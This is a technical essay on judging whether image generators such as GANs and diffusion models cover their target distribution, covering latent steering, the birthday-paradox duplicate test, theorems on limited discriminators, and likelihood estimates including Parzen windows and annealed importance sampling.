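In diffusion models, a straight line may poorly describe how an attribute varies, even between its two extremes. *Beyond the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) measured where an attribute's intermediate levels lie in relation to the line joining its extremes. On a scale from 0 (exactly along the line) to 1 (at right angles to it), these levels usually scored above 0.7.

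### A working direction for glasses on too few faces

Suppose that 10% of real faces have glasses but only 1% of the generator's faces do. The generator has a direction n for glasses and draws them whenever n·z is above 2.33. For random seeds, n·z follows a standard normal distribution, so it exceeds 2.33 in 1% of samples. A generator that drew glasses on 10% of faces, the correct frequency, could use the same direction with a threshold of 1.28. The table shows how many faces would have glasses after a step along n.

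| Step added along n | Generator with too few glasses | Correct generator |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 10% |
| 2 | 37% | 76% |
| 4 | 95% | 99.7% |

With a step of 4, both generators put glasses on nearly every face, so a figure with ten edited faces would look much the same for either. The error is in the threshold, which the direction does not include. A sheet of 64 random samples would be far more informative, because it would show no glasses 53% of the time if 1% of the generator's faces had them, but only 0.1% of the time if 10% did.

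Shen and colleagues' progressive GAN behaved much like the faulty generator in this example. They generated as many as 500,000 faces, partly to get enough with glasses, yet their direction then added glasses without difficulty. Recent experiments on diffusion models also show that steering can reliably produce an attribute regardless of how common it was beforehand. In *General and Efficient Steering of Diffusion Models* (2026), blond men make up only 1% of the CelebA training data, but steering towards that combination succeeded 68.4% of the time. *Attention, May I Have Your Decision?* (2026) reports that steering FLUX, a text-to-image model, towards women raised their share of its images from 61% to 98%, while steering it towards men raised theirs from 39% to 95%. Nobody could have worked out the original split from the steered images.

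Steering may fail when an attribute is extremely rare in training. In *Concept Reachability in Diffusion Models*, Aparicio Rodriguez, Miscouridou and Borovykh (2025) trained models on pictures of two overlapping coloured shapes and varied how often a given colour or shape appeared in a given position. As the feature became rarer, the success rate of steering fell gradually until about 1% of training images had it, then dropped sharply. They found a similar threshold in CelebA for gender and hats. Above the threshold, successful steering is weak evidence of how common an attribute was in training.

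Steering can produce combinations absent from the model's training data. When Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues removed every training image with a square in front, prompts for a red triangle behind a green square failed, but a steering vector produced that picture more than half the time. They had fitted the vector to images of the target, so its success shows that the model can be made to draw more than it does from prompts alone.

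### Does good control imply variety?

Gandikota and Bau (2025), in *Distilling Diversity and Control in Diffusion Models*, provide the most direct test. They trained "sliders" for attributes such as age and smiling on SDXL, a text-to-image model. A slider slightly adjusts the model's weights instead of its seed, but serves the same purpose as a latent direction. They then applied the sliders, without retraining them, to distilled versions of SDXL, which other researchers had trained to generate images in far fewer steps.

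The sliders still worked in a distilled version of the model called DMD. The age slider changed the image's CLIP score by 17.8%, compared with 20.4% in the original model, and the smile slider by 21.4%, compared with 19.7%. But distillation had made the images less varied. Gandikota and Bau generated 100 images for each of five prompts and measured the average distance between images from the same prompt, using a metric designed to match human judgments of similarity. The average fell from 0.337 in the original to 0.264 after distillation, and from 0.484 to 0.347 for the prompt "person". DMD's FID was also worse, at 15.52 compared with 12.74. A model can therefore lose about a fifth of its variety by this measure while its sliders work about as well as before.

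### Searching for an attribute that is missing

If the face generator never produced glasses, none of the three search methods would reveal this. Principal components describe only the variation in the generator's own vectors, and Voynov and Babenko's search likewise uses only generated images. The classifier method starts from a named attribute, but given "glasses" it would still select the 10,000 highest-scoring faces, perhaps ones with heavy eyebrows or dark shadows round the eyes, and return a direction for those. Someone who looked at the images might notice that none had glasses, but only because they had thought to search for glasses.

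The lack of a direction may reflect the training data or a fault in the generator. Härkönen and colleagues found no direction that moved a face sideways in StyleGAN2, a later version of StyleGAN. They attribute this to the training photographs, in which all the faces were carefully aligned, so the generator correctly kept them in place. A generator trained on unaligned photographs could also lack this direction because it never produced off-centre faces. Only a comparison with the training photographs would distinguish the two cases.

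## Can a generator pass all three tests and still miss most of the distribution?

A generator can pass all three tests and still miss most of the distribution, as a simple example shows. The target distribution is uniform on a circle, as in the earlier interpolation examples. The generator takes a seed u between 0 and 1 and outputs the point at 36u degrees, so its outputs evenly cover a 36-degree arc and never reach the other 324 degrees.

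If 1,000 training points are drawn at random from the whole circle, the chance that none lies within r degrees of a given point is (1 − r/180)¹⁰⁰⁰, wherever that point is. The average distance to the nearest training point is therefore 180/1001, or about 0.18 degrees, for both generated and held-out points. A nearest-neighbour check finds no copying, and a three-sample test wouldn't either, except by chance.

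Interpolating from seed u₁ to seed u₂ moves the output steadily from 36u₁ to 36u₂ degrees, and every frame lies exactly on the circle. Like the earlier generator that covered half the circle, this one gets a better path-length score than a perfect generator. It also has a latent direction that works from any starting point, since adding 0.1 to u always turns the output by 3.6 degrees as long as u stays between 0 and 1. This direction controls the angle, which is the only property that varies in the data.

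The total variation distance between two distributions is half the total absolute difference between their densities. It runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. Per degree, the target density is 1/360 everywhere, while the generated density is 1/36 on the arc and 0 elsewhere. The distance is

½ · [36 · (1/36 − 1/360) + 324 · (1/360)] = ½ · (0.9 + 0.9) = 0.9.

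The generator passes all three tests but misses 90% of the data. On a circle, a plot of the angles would reveal this. Nobody can draw such a plot for faces, because nobody has a complete list of the ways faces vary. Li and Malik (2018) argue in *On the Implicit Assumptions of GANs* that looking at samples does not help either, because people cannot remember enough images to notice that a generator is less diverse than its training set.

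### What a limited discriminator cannot detect

GAN training would probably not settle on a single arc. The average position of points on the whole circle is its centre, while the average for points on the arc is 0.98 of a radius from that centre. A discriminator that only added up coordinates could detect the difference.

But the generator could miss just as much of the circle by covering only 1,000 evenly spaced arcs, each 0.036 degrees long. The total variation distance is still 0.9. Suppose the discriminator's output is a sum of waves around the circle, each with fewer than 1,000 cycles. Its average over the arcs equals its average over the whole circle, because each wave's values at evenly spaced points cancel out. The discriminator therefore gives the generator no signal to fill the gaps. A discriminator that included waves with more cycles could detect these gaps, but it would miss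 those left by a generator with more and shorter arcs.

Arora, Ge and colleagues (2017), in *Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)*, proved a general result of this kind for neural networks. They define the neural net distance between two distributions μ and ν as the largest difference in average output that any discriminator of a given design can achieve:

d(μ, ν) = max over D of |E_μ[D(x)] − E_ν[D(x)]|.

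Now take m images at random from the target distribution, and let a generator output only these, all equally often. If the discriminator has p adjustable parameters, the neural net distance between this short list and the full target distribution is almost certainly at most ε once

m ≥ c · p · log(Lp/ε) / ε².

Here c is a constant, and L limits how quickly the discriminator's output changes as its parameters change. (This is the version for outputs between 0 and 1 and a training objective that simply compares averages. The full theorem covers other objectives, with extra constants.)

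The proof combines two facts. For a single fixed discriminator, the average output over m random images is very unlikely to differ from its average over the whole target distribution by more than ε, and the chance shrinks exponentially as mε² grows. Discriminators with almost the same parameters also give almost the same outputs, so it is enough to check a finite collection of roughly e^(p·log(Lp/ε)) of them. When mε² is a few times larger than p·log(Lp/ε), it is unlikely that any discriminator in the collection can distinguish the m images from the target distribution.

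The m images can be any random sample from the target distribution, including images outside the training set. Training the discriminator on more real images would not help, because the limit comes from its number of parameters. Arora and colleagues add that if the human visual cortex is also a network of moderate size, a small neural net distance could be enough to make the samples look realistic to people.

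With a million parameters, ε = 0.1, and c and L both set to 1 for illustration, m is about 1.6 billion images, which makes the bound less alarming. The theorem guarantees that a list this long is enough to keep the discriminator within ε, but it doesn't establish whether 100,000 images would be enough. The theorem matters because the length of the list grows only slightly faster than the number of parameters, while the number of distinct faces multiplies with every additional feature that can vary.

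The missing images also matter more than the gaps on the circle. With 1,000 arcs, every missing point has a substitute less than a fifth of a degree away, but substitutes this close are no longer guaranteed in a space with many dimensions. *Are GANs Truly Distributive Learners?* (Aiylam, Alam and Wang, 2018), the notes of a lecture by Aleksander Mądry, explains why for a bell-curve distribution scaled so that a typical point has length 1. Two random points are about 1.41 apart, and a new random point will almost certainly be at least 1.2 from everything on a list of such points, unless the list is exponentially long in the number of dimensions.

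An unlimited discriminator could distinguish any finite list from the target distribution. However, Arora and colleagues show that distances based on unlimited or very flexible discriminators stay large even between two finite samples from the same distribution, so even a perfect generator's samples would appear far from a training set. Limiting the discriminator's size avoids this problem but makes low variety harder to detect.

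The theorem proves that a generator can be nearly optimal while producing few distinct images, but not that ordinary training finds such a generator. Arora and Zhang therefore checked whether trained GANs had this lack of variety.

### The birthday paradox test

In a room of 23 people, the chance that two share a birthday is slightly more than half, because 23 people form 253 pairs. Arora and Zhang use the same effect to estimate how many different images a generator can produce:

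1. Generate a batch of s images from random seeds.
2. Compute the distance between every two images in the batch and keep the 20 closest pairs.
3. Look at these pairs and decide whether any of them are near-duplicates.
4. Repeat with new batches, and find the batch size at which about half of the batches contain a duplicate.

If the generator produces N images equally often, the chance that a batch of s contains no duplicate is

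(1 − 1/N) · (1 − 2/N) · … · (1 − (s − 1)/N) ≈ exp(−s²/2N).

Setting this to 1/2 gives N ≈ s²/(2 ln 2), or about 0.72s². A 50% chance of a duplicate among 400 samples therefore implies about 115,000 equally likely images. Arora and Zhang use the rougher rule N ≈ s², which gives 160,000. With 160,000 equally likely images, the chance of a duplicate among 400 samples would be 39%.

In 2017 they applied the test to three GANs trained on CelebA: a DCGAN; MIX+DCGAN, which combined three DCGAN generators with three discriminators; and ALI (Adversarially Learned Inference), which trains an encoder together with the generator. For faces they used Euclidean distance between pixels, which they found worked well because the faces are centred and aligned.

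| Model | Batch size for a 50% chance of a duplicate | Equally likely images, by the formula | By the rule N ≈ s² |
|---|---|---|---|
| DCGAN | about 400 | 115,000 | 160,000 |
| MIX+DCGAN | about 400 | 115,000 | 160,000 |
| ALI | about 1,000 | 721,000 | 1,000,000 |

By either calculation, the two DCGAN models produced fewer distinct faces than the roughly 200,000 photographs in CelebA, but the duplicates were not copies of training photographs. The DCGAN is thus a real counterpart of the arc, although the evidence for smooth transitions and working latent arithmetic comes from Radford and colleagues, who trained networks with the same architecture on other images.

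The result for MIX+DCGAN also shows that visual impressions of diversity can be unreliable. Arora and colleagues had looked at samples and judged MIX+DCGAN's faces more faithful and more diverse than a plain DCGAN's, but the birthday test gave the same figure for both.

These estimates are rough. Arora and Zhang also report a 90% chance of a duplicate in batches of 640, for which the formula gives 89,000 images instead of 115,000. They do not say how many batches they drew. If they had drawn 20 batches of 400 and found duplicates in ten, the 95% confidence interval for the chance of a duplicate would run from 27% to 73%, which corresponds to about 250,000 down to 60,000 images.

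The published figures also changed in the 2018 conference version, *Do GANs learn the distribution?* (Arora, Risteski and Zhang). According to Manisha and Gujar's 2018 survey of GAN theory, *Generative Adversarial Networks (GANs)*, that version gives batch sizes of 800 for DCGAN and MIX+DCGAN and 1,200 for ALI. The formula then gives about 460,000 and 1 million faces. The new DCGAN estimate is four times the earlier one and more than twice the size of the training set. Either number is tiny compared with the variety of possible face images, but the claim that a DCGAN produces fewer faces than it was trained on depends on the earlier figures.

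### Cars, frogs and larger discriminators

CIFAR-10 was harder to test because pixel distances are uninformative for its varied pictures. Arora and Zhang compared features from a classifier instead. With a DCGAN, the closest pairs were mostly blurry blobs, so they switched to a Stacked GAN, which was then the best generator for this dataset. It generates images of a requested class, and they tested each class separately.

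| Class | Batch size for a duplicate in more than half of batches | Equally likely images, by the formula |
|---|---|---|
| Cars, frogs | 50 | 1,800 |
| Cats, trucks | 100 | 7,200 |
| Horses | 200 | 29,000 |
| Dogs | 300 | 65,000 |
| Aeroplanes, birds, deer, ships | 500 | 180,000 |

CIFAR-10 has 6,000 images of each class. The generator's figure falls below that only for cars and frogs, but the figures differ a hundredfold between classes, which a single figure for the whole generator would have hidden. Here too, the nearest training image looked quite different from the duplicates.

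Arora and Zhang also tested whether larger discriminators lead to more variety, as the theory suggests they might. They trained a series of DCGANs on faces, increasing only the number of channels in the discriminator's layers. The largest discriminator was roughly 64 times the size of the smallest. Variety, measured as the square of the batch size needed to find a duplicate, grew almost in proportion to the discriminator's size before levelling off.

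This result fits the theory but does not follow from the theorem, which shows only that a generator can satisfy a small discriminator with few images. Larger discriminators may also improve training in other ways. Arora and Zhang call the experiment a crude first test and say its conclusion needs more extensive checking.

### When some images are more likely than others

The formula assumes that all N images are equally likely, as Borji points out. If a generator produced one image 10% of the time and never repeated any other, its support would be unlimited. Yet a batch of only 20 would contain that image at least twice with probability

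1 − 0.9²⁰ − 20 · 0.1 · 0.9¹⁹ ≈ 0.61.

Arora and Zhang discuss this example and reply that such unevenness would be a failure of training. The reply is convincing when one image makes up 10% of the output. But a generator that produced one face 0.42% of the time and otherwise never repeated itself would also have a duplicate in half of its batches of 400. This would be a far smaller fault than being able to produce only 115,000 faces, and a user could fix it by discarding that face.

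The two cases are easy to tell apart by comparing the duplicates from many batches. A single overused image would keep reappearing, while a small but even support would produce a different duplicate nearly every time. The Stacked GAN tended to overuse one particular picture when generating cars.

Arora and Zhang offer two theorems to extend the test to uneven distributions, and both need correction. According to the first, if a set of N images has a combined probability of ρ, the chance of a duplicate among M samples is at least 1 − exp(−M²ρ/2N). The ρ in the exponent should be ρ², because both images in a matching pair have to come from the set. This makes little difference when ρ is close to 1. But if 100,000 images shared a tenth of the probability and nothing else ever repeated, 1,000 samples would contain a duplicate about 5% of the time, while the theorem's lower bound is 39%.

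The second theorem works backwards from γ, the observed chance of a duplicate. Its statement puts a logarithm outside a square root, while the proof has it inside. The version in the statement cannot be right, since with 400 samples and a 50% chance of a duplicate it gives a negative number of images. The proof gives

β ≤ 2M / (−3 + √(9 + (24/M) · ln(1/(1 − γ)))),

where β = 1/Σp(x)² and p(x) is the probability of image x. This quantity is an effective number of images. It equals N when N images are equally likely and is smaller when some are more common than others. For M = 400 and γ = 0.5, the limit is about 115,500, almost the same as the simple formula's result.

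The theorem also states that a set of limited size contains nearly all of the generator's probability, but this follows only if the probability is spread evenly over the set. The generator with one overused face is a counterexample, because its effective number of images is only about 57,000 but no small set contains most of its output. The birthday test can therefore put an upper limit on the effective number of images, but not on the size of the support.

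### What counts as a duplicate?

A GAN's seeds vary continuously, so two samples are almost never identical in every pixel. Aiylam and colleagues consider this a bigger problem than uneven probabilities, because it is unclear how to apply the birthday argument to an infinite support, or even what "duplicate" means there. Arora and Zhang rely on people to judge which images are near-duplicates, so the result depends on how alike two images must be to count as duplicates.

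A slightly stricter judge of duplicates could make the same generator seem much more varied. On the circle, suppose two points count as duplicates if they are within a certain number of degrees of each other. Halving this tolerance halves the chance that a random pair matches, so the estimated number of images doubles. If images vary in ten independent ways and the tolerance is halved for each, the estimate rises by a factor of 2¹⁰, or 1,024, and the batch size needed for a duplicate rises by a factor of 32, from 400 to 12,800.

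Arora and Zhang argue that their figures are upper limits, because a better distance measure could only show the judge more duplicates. The computer selects only 20 of the 79,800 pairs in a batch of 400 for the judge to inspect, and it may well miss a pair in which one face is shifted slightly. Their argument holds if the judge applies a fixed standard for what counts as a duplicate, but it doesn't establish what that standard should be.

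The most useful comparison missing from Arora and Zhang's results is the same test on batches of real photographs. Real faces are not evenly distributed either, so even a perfect generator would produce some near-duplicates. CelebA shows about 11,000 different people. If each had the same number of photographs, a random batch of 400 would contain about seven pairs showing the same person, so a judge who counted those as duplicates would find some in almost every batch. Without a test on real photographs, a batch size of 400 can be compared with other generators' results but not with the value a perfect generator would give.

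*GAIT* (2019), a paper on measuring diversity with geometry, replaces the human judge with a distance threshold. If c of the m(m − 1) ordered pairs among m samples are closer than the threshold, the estimated number of distinct images is m(m − 1)/c. On a two-dimensional summary of MNIST digits, an automatic rule for choosing the threshold gave an estimate of about 8. To evaluate GANs, the researchers used 1,000 real digits to choose a threshold that gave about 10, the number of digit classes. This provides the missing reference to real data, but it also confirms that the estimate depends heavily on the threshold, which determines whether the test counts kinds of image (if loose) or individual pictures (if strict).

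The birthday test also requires sharp images. Arora and Zhang could not get a clear result for variational autoencoders trained on CelebA, because the eyes, hair and mouths were too blurry to decide whether two faces were the same. The test therefore cannot show whether GANs are more or less varied than blurrier models. When Arora and Zhang tested DCGANs trained on bedrooms, the five closest pairs all shared the corrupting noise pattern described earlier. Once they ignored such images, even the most similar pairs did not look alike.

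Classifiers provide further evidence of low diversity that doesn't depend on judging duplicates. Aiylam and colleagues describe experiments in which Santurkar, Schmidt and Mądry used classifiers to label the attributes of generated faces and scenes. Several GANs produced these attributes in proportions far from the roughly even target, though ALI came close. Santurkar, Schmidt and Mądry also found that a classifier trained on hundreds of thousands of GAN images did only about as well as one trained on a few hundred real images. Image defects could contribute to the classifier's poor performance, but together with the duplicates, this result makes a strong case that these early GANs fell well short of the target distribution.

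### Does adding an encoder prevent the problem?

In ALI and the similar BiGAN, an encoder turns each real image x into a seed E(x). The discriminator receives either a real image with its encoded seed or a generated image with the seed that produced it, and is trained to distinguish the two kinds of pair. Researchers hoped this would force the generator and encoder to learn meaningful seeds and so reduce mode collapse. ALI's results in the birthday test gave some support for this.

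Arora, Risteski and Zhang (2017), in *Theoretical Limitations of Encoder-Decoder GAN architectures*, proved that the training objective does not guarantee it. They constructed a generator and encoder that score almost perfectly without learning anything useful:

1. Replace a small share of the pixels in every real image, for example every hundredth one, with random noise that people would not notice.
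2. Let the encoder read off these noisy pixels and return them as the seed.
3. Store m random images from the target distribution, and divide the latent space into m equally likely regions, one for each image.
4. For a given seed, let the generator output the stored image for its region, with the seed written into the noisy pixels.

In both kinds of pair, the seed now matches the noise in the image. The only difference is that the generated pictures come from a limited list. By an argument similar to the proof of the earlier theorem, no discriminator with p parameters can distinguish the two kinds of pair by more than ε when m is roughly p·log²(p/ε)/ε². The seeds carry no information about the contents of the real images.

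This construction would pass a nearest-neighbour check if the stored images were not training images. But it would fail an interpolation test, because its output would jump from one stored image to the next. It proves that a generator can score well on the objective despite low variety, but not that trained encoder-based GANs behave this way. Arora, Risteski and Zhang leave open the possibility that training avoids such solutions, so their theorem is compatible with ALI's better result.

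### Can a better discriminator guarantee variety?

Several papers look for conditions under which a successful GAN must cover the target distribution. *On the Discrimination-Generalization Tradeoff in GANs* (2017) proves that if weighted sums of the discriminators can approximate every bounded continuous function, the neural net distance is zero only when the two distributions are identical. This is consistent with the theorem of Arora and colleagues, which concerns distances that are small but not zero. The paper also proves that results on a finite sample carry over to the full distribution if the set of discriminators is small enough, whatever the size of the generator. A designer therefore needs a set of discriminators rich enough for the first result but small enough for the second.

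*Approximability of Discriminators Implies Diversity in GANs* (2018) proposes choosing discriminators to suit a class of generators. If they suit it well enough, a small neural net distance implies a small Wasserstein distance, which is the average distance that probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. When the modes are far apart, dropping many of them makes the Wasserstein distance large. The guarantee must exclude generators that can store the long lists in Arora and colleagues' theorem, because their neural net distance is small but their Wasserstein distance can be large. Its usefulness depends on whether real image generators belong to a suitable class.

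*PacGAN* (2017) gives the discriminator several images at once instead of one. This can help in the arc example, because two points from the arc are always within 36 degrees of each other, while two random points on the circle are that close only 20% of the time. The total variation distance rises from 0.9 for single points to 0.99 for pairs. The method is less suited to a generator with 115,000 equally likely faces, because only one pair in 115,000 would be a duplicate.

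*Forward Super-Resolution* (2021) addresses how GANs can learn complicated distributions efficiently when theory shows that much simpler ones are computationally hard to learn. It presents a theory in which distributions with a hierarchical structure can be learned efficiently. Low variety is therefore not an inevitable result of GAN training, but this result applies only to targets with the assumed structure.

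Better training alone may not make a generator cover the distribution. *Minimax Optimality (Probably) Doesn't Imply Distribution Learning for GANs* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2022) shows that, if certain pseudorandom generators exist, a GAN can reach the true optimum of its objective with unlimited data and still not learn the distribution. A pseudorandom generator stretches a short string of random bits into a longer one that no fast program can distinguish from truly random bits. One that turned 100 bits into 200 could produce at most 2¹⁰⁰ of the 2²⁰⁰ possible strings, so it would miss almost all of them.

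The birthday test would not expose such a generator in practice either, since duplicates would appear only after about 2⁵⁰ (a quadrillion) samples. Cryptographers generally assume that these pseudorandom generators exist, but nobody has proved it. The result also gives no reason to expect a GAN trained on photographs to learn such a generator.

### Why variety is not the same as coverage

Later researchers have used the birthday test to assess their own generators. *Learning Generative Models of Tissue Organization with Supervised GANs* (2020) applies it to images of cells. A simple baseline that drew directly on the dataset looked perfect on measures of cell shape and overall statistics, but the number of different images it could produce depended largely on the size of the dataset. Counting distinct images could reveal this limitation, which the shape measures could not detect.

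Izutov (2018), in *High Diversity Attribute Guided Face Generation with GANs*, trained a face generator on about 20,000 photographs and found candidate duplicates by comparing features from FaceNet, a network trained to recognise people. Duplicates appeared in batches of 250, which gives about 60,000 faces by the rule N ≈ s², or three times the size of the training set. Izutov presents this as high diversity. Yet the same rule gave 160,000 faces for the DCGAN in Arora and Zhang's preprint, and that count looked poor only because the DCGAN's training set was ten times the size of Izutov's. Comparing the count with the size of the training set is a poor way to judge coverage, since the target distribution contains far more faces than either training set. The two counts are also hard to compare because they rely on different distance measures.

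A high count can also come from the wrong images. A generator of random static would practically never produce a duplicate, but it would cover none of the target distribution. Leaving out a whole kind of face may also hardly affect the count. Suppose 10% of real faces have glasses, all faces are equally likely, and a generator matches the target except that it never produces glasses. If a perfect generator needed batches of 400 for an even chance of a duplicate, this one would need batches of about 379, because it can still produce 90% of the possible faces. That difference would be far too small to detect with 20 batches of each size.

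## Would a likelihood have settled the question?

The visual tests and the birthday test are substitutes for the log-likelihood that GANs lack. A likelihood would penalize a model for missing kinds of image, but the other tests would still be needed. Theis and colleagues argue that likelihood and sample quality are largely independent when images have many pixels, so a good result on one is weak evidence about the other.

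### How 99% noise costs less than 5 nats

A model can produce perfect samples and still have a very low likelihood on held-out images. A lookup table that prints stored training photographs is one example. Adding noise too faint to see gives it a density, concentrated close to each stored photograph. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, and a held-out 32 by 32 colour image differs from the nearest stored one by 0.1 in each of its 3,072 values, the distance alone lowers the image's log-density by 3,072 · 0.1² / (2 · 0.01²), or about 154,000 nats.

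The opposite can also happen, by an argument that Theis and colleagues credit to van den Oord and Dambre (2015). Let p be the density of a good model and q the density of pure noise. A third model draws 1% of its samples from p and the rest from q, so its density is

m(x) = 0.01 · p(x) + 0.99 · q(x).

Since q(x) cannot be negative, m(x) is at least 0.01 · p(x). Taking logarithms gives

log m(x) ≥ log p(x) − log 100,

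and log 100 is about 4.61. This holds for every image, so the average over held-out images also falls by at most 4.61 nats, even though 99 samples in 100 are static.

On CIFAR-10, the log-likelihoods of different models can differ by thousands of nats. Researchers often convert these figures to bits per dimension. The survey *Image Generation Models* (2026) gives the formula as the negative log-likelihood divided by N · log 2, where N is the number of pixel values. For a CIFAR-10 image, a difference of 4.61 nats is 0.002 bits per dimension, which could disappear when a paper rounds its score to two decimal places.

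The same argument applies to copying. If q is the lookup table instead of noise, 99% of the samples are training photographs, and the held-out likelihood still falls by at most 4.61 nats. A good score on held-out images therefore does not rule out copying. Comparing it with the score on training images would reveal the copying, because the model would assign enormous densities to the stored photographs.

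Wrong proportions also lower the likelihood very little. Suppose a face model is perfect except that 1% of its faces have glasses instead of 10%. Its log-likelihood is lower by log 10 on the tenth of held-out photographs that show glasses and higher by log(0.99/0.9) on the rest, so the average falls by 0.14 nats per photograph. Counting glasses on a few sheets of samples would reveal the fault more easily.

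Theis and colleagues do not conclude that likelihood is a bad measure. The model that produces 99% noise would still be useful for classifying a real image or filling in its missing pixels. If log p(x) exceeds log q(x) by 1,000 for that image, the odds that it came from the good component are about e⁹⁹⁵ to 1, so the noise component has almost no effect on the answer.

### Why Parzen windows preferred averages to real digits

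The first GAN papers reported a substitute for the likelihood, the Parzen window estimate. Bengio, Yao and Cho (2014), in *Bounding the Test Log-Likelihood of Generative Models*, trace it to work by Breuleux and colleagues and describe three steps:

1. Generate K images, x₁ to x_K.
2. Place a Gaussian of width σ on each and average them: f(x) = (1/K) · Σ N(x; x_k, σ²I).
3. Compute the average of log f(x) over the test images.

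Researchers choose σ by trying several values on a separate set of real images. With this method, Goodfellow and colleagues reported 225 nats for their GAN on MNIST, against 214 for the best of the three older models they listed. *Conditional Generative Adversarial Nets* (2014) introduced GANs that generate a requested class. It reported 132 nats and also used the estimate to decide when to stop training.

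Theis and colleagues showed how misleading these figures are. They used k-means, a simple clustering method, to summarize the MNIST training set as 10,000 average digits, then drew 10,000 samples from those averages. They compared these samples' score with published scores and with the score of real training digits treated as samples.

| Source of the samples | Parzen estimate on MNIST (nats) |
|---|---|
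| k-means averages | 313 |
| Real digits | 243 |
| GAN | 225 |

The k-means model beat samples from the true distribution by 70 nats. Its actual log-likelihood is minus infinity, because it can produce only 10,000 exact images.

The likely reason is that the estimate is higher when samples lie closer to the test digits. An MNIST digit has 784 pixels, so if every sample moved 10% closer to the test digits and σ shrank to match, the estimate would rise by 784 · log(1/0.9), or about 83 nats. An average of several similar digits lacks the quirks of each, so it tends to lie closer to a new digit than a real digit does.

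Drawing more samples improves the estimate, but not enough. In *Adversarial Autoencoders*, Makhzani, Goodfellow and colleagues (2015) compared estimates based on 10,000 and 10 million samples. The GAN's score rose by 161 nats, from 225 to 386, while its lead over the best older model in the first GAN paper was only 11 nats. They call the available likelihood measures for such models "deeply flawed". Theis and colleagues found that even for patches of 6 by 6 pixels, getting close to the true value would take an infeasible number of samples.

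The error also varies between models, so the estimate can rank them wrongly. Bengio and colleagues proved that a related estimator is, on average, no higher than the true log-likelihood. They applied it, with 150,000 samples, to three older kinds of generative network trained on black-and-white MNIST digits. It gave −132 nats for a deep Boltzmann machine, −170 for a restricted Boltzmann machine and −325 for a deep belief network. Their more accurate comparison method gave −76.5, −64.1 and −57, reversing the ranking. Part of the error came from slow sampling, since these networks take many steps to move from one kind of digit to another. GANs avoid this problem because each sample comes from an independent seed.

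### How annealed importance sampling works

The more accurate method was annealed importance sampling, which Wu and colleagues applied to GANs in 2016. They first gave the generator a density by adding Gaussian noise of variance σ² to each pixel of its output. The density of a real image x is then an average over all seeds z:

p_σ(x) = ∫ p(z) · N(x; G(z), σ²I) dz.

The simplest way to estimate this integral is to draw random seeds and average the Gaussian term. That is exactly the Parzen estimate, and it fails because almost every random seed gives an image quite unlike x. Annealed importance sampling instead moves seeds gradually towards those that fit, through a sequence of intermediate distributions proportional to

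f_t(z) = p(z) · N(x; G(z), σ²I)^β_t,

where β_t rises from 0 to 1. At 0, the real image has no influence and the seeds are random. At 1, only seeds whose output resembles the image remain likely. The procedure for one image is:

1. Draw a random seed and give it a weight of 1.
2. Increase β slightly, and multiply the weight by the Gaussian term raised to the power of that increase.
3. Move the seed by a random step that favours seeds likely under the current distribution.
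4. Repeat until β reaches 1.
5. Run the whole procedure several times and average the final weights.

The average weight is an unbiased estimate of p_σ(x). Its logarithm is too low on average, because the logarithm of an average exceeds the average of the logarithms. Wu and colleagues used 10,000 intermediate distributions and 16 runs for each image.

Annealed importance sampling tends to make a GAN's generator look worse than it is, although Bengio and colleagues warn that the method usually gives optimistic results. Their concern applies to models such as Boltzmann machines, where the method estimates a normalizing constant whose logarithm is subtracted when computing the log-likelihood, so an underestimate makes the likelihood look too high. For a GAN, the method estimates the density itself, so an underestimate lowers the likelihood.

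Wu and colleagues measured the error with bidirectional Monte Carlo. They generated an image with the model, so they knew a seed that had produced it. Starting from that seed, they ran the sequence backwards, from β = 1 to β = 0, which gives an estimate that is too high on average. The true value should lie between the forward and backward estimates. The gap was between 0.6 and 1.5 nats for five of their six networks and about 10 nats for the sixth, a GAN. This check works only on generated images, and the error on real ones could be larger.

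### What the likelihoods of 2016 showed

Wu and colleagues trained GANs, variational autoencoders (VAEs) and generative moment matching networks (GMMNs) on MNIST, using latent vectors of 10 or 50 numbers. GMMNs have no discriminator and learn by matching statistics of generated and real images. The table gives average log-likelihoods in nats for 1,000 test and 1,000 training digits.

| Model | Test | Training | Difference | Parzen estimate on test digits |
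|---|---|---|---|---|
| VAE-50 | 991 | 1,299 | 307 | 351 |
| GAN-50 | 627 | 648 | 21 | 300 |
| GMMN-50 | 593 | 607 | 14 | 277 |
| VAE-10 | 705 | 791 | 86 | 409 |
| GAN-10 | 329 | 347 | 18 | 260 |
| GMMN-10 | 347 | 359 | 12 | 263 |

Samples from GAN-10 and GAN-50 looked equally good to Wu and colleagues, but the two networks' likelihoods differed by almost 300 nats. The Parzen estimate put this difference at 41 nats and wrongly ranked VAE-10 above VAE-50.

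GAN-50 scored almost the same on training and test digits throughout training. Wu and colleagues take this as evidence that it was not memorizing its training data. VAE-50 overfitted far more but still scored 364 nats higher than GAN-50 on the test digits. A model can therefore overfit less than another and still fit the data much worse.

As with the average similarities discussed earlier, a few copies would barely change these figures. Wu and colleagues included 0.01 among the noise variances they tried for GAN-50. At that variance, a digit that the network reproduced exactly could score about 1,070 nats, about 420 more than the training average. Memorizing 1% of the training digits would therefore raise that average by about 4 nats, well within its reported uncertainty of 21 nats.

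### Why 37 ones and a single two cost so little

GAN-50 also produced digits in the wrong proportions. Among 100 samples, Wu and colleagues counted 37 ones and a single two, where about ten of each would be right. This imbalance explains almost none of the 364-nat difference, even though it looks serious.

For an image of a two, the model's density is roughly the share of twos among its samples multiplied by the density of that image among its twos. If that share is a tenth of what it should be, so is the density, and the log-density falls by log 10, or about 2.3 nats. Even if every digit's share were ten times too low, which is impossible because the shares add up to 100%, the average log-density would fall by only 2.3 nats. Assuming that the other eight digits shared the remaining 62 samples equally, the actual fall would be about 0.3 nats, because the surplus of ones raises the density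 of real ones.

Wu and colleagues attribute the GANs' low scores to the networks' failure to learn finer variation within each digit. When σ suits the model, the score depends mainly on how far each real digit is from the closest image the generator can make. As a rough estimate, a difference of 364 nats over 784 pixels would then mean that GAN-50's closest images were about 60% farther from the real digits than VAE-50's.

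That comparison favours VAEs, because their training rewards accurate reconstruction. The likelihood revealed a large fault that was invisible in the samples, but it was barely affected by the skewed digit frequencies, which were easy to count.

### Is the added noise to blame?

A variance of 0.01 means a standard deviation of 0.1, a tenth of the range from black to white. Digits with that much noise would look grainy. The likelihood is therefore for a noisy version of the GAN, one that nobody would use to make pictures.

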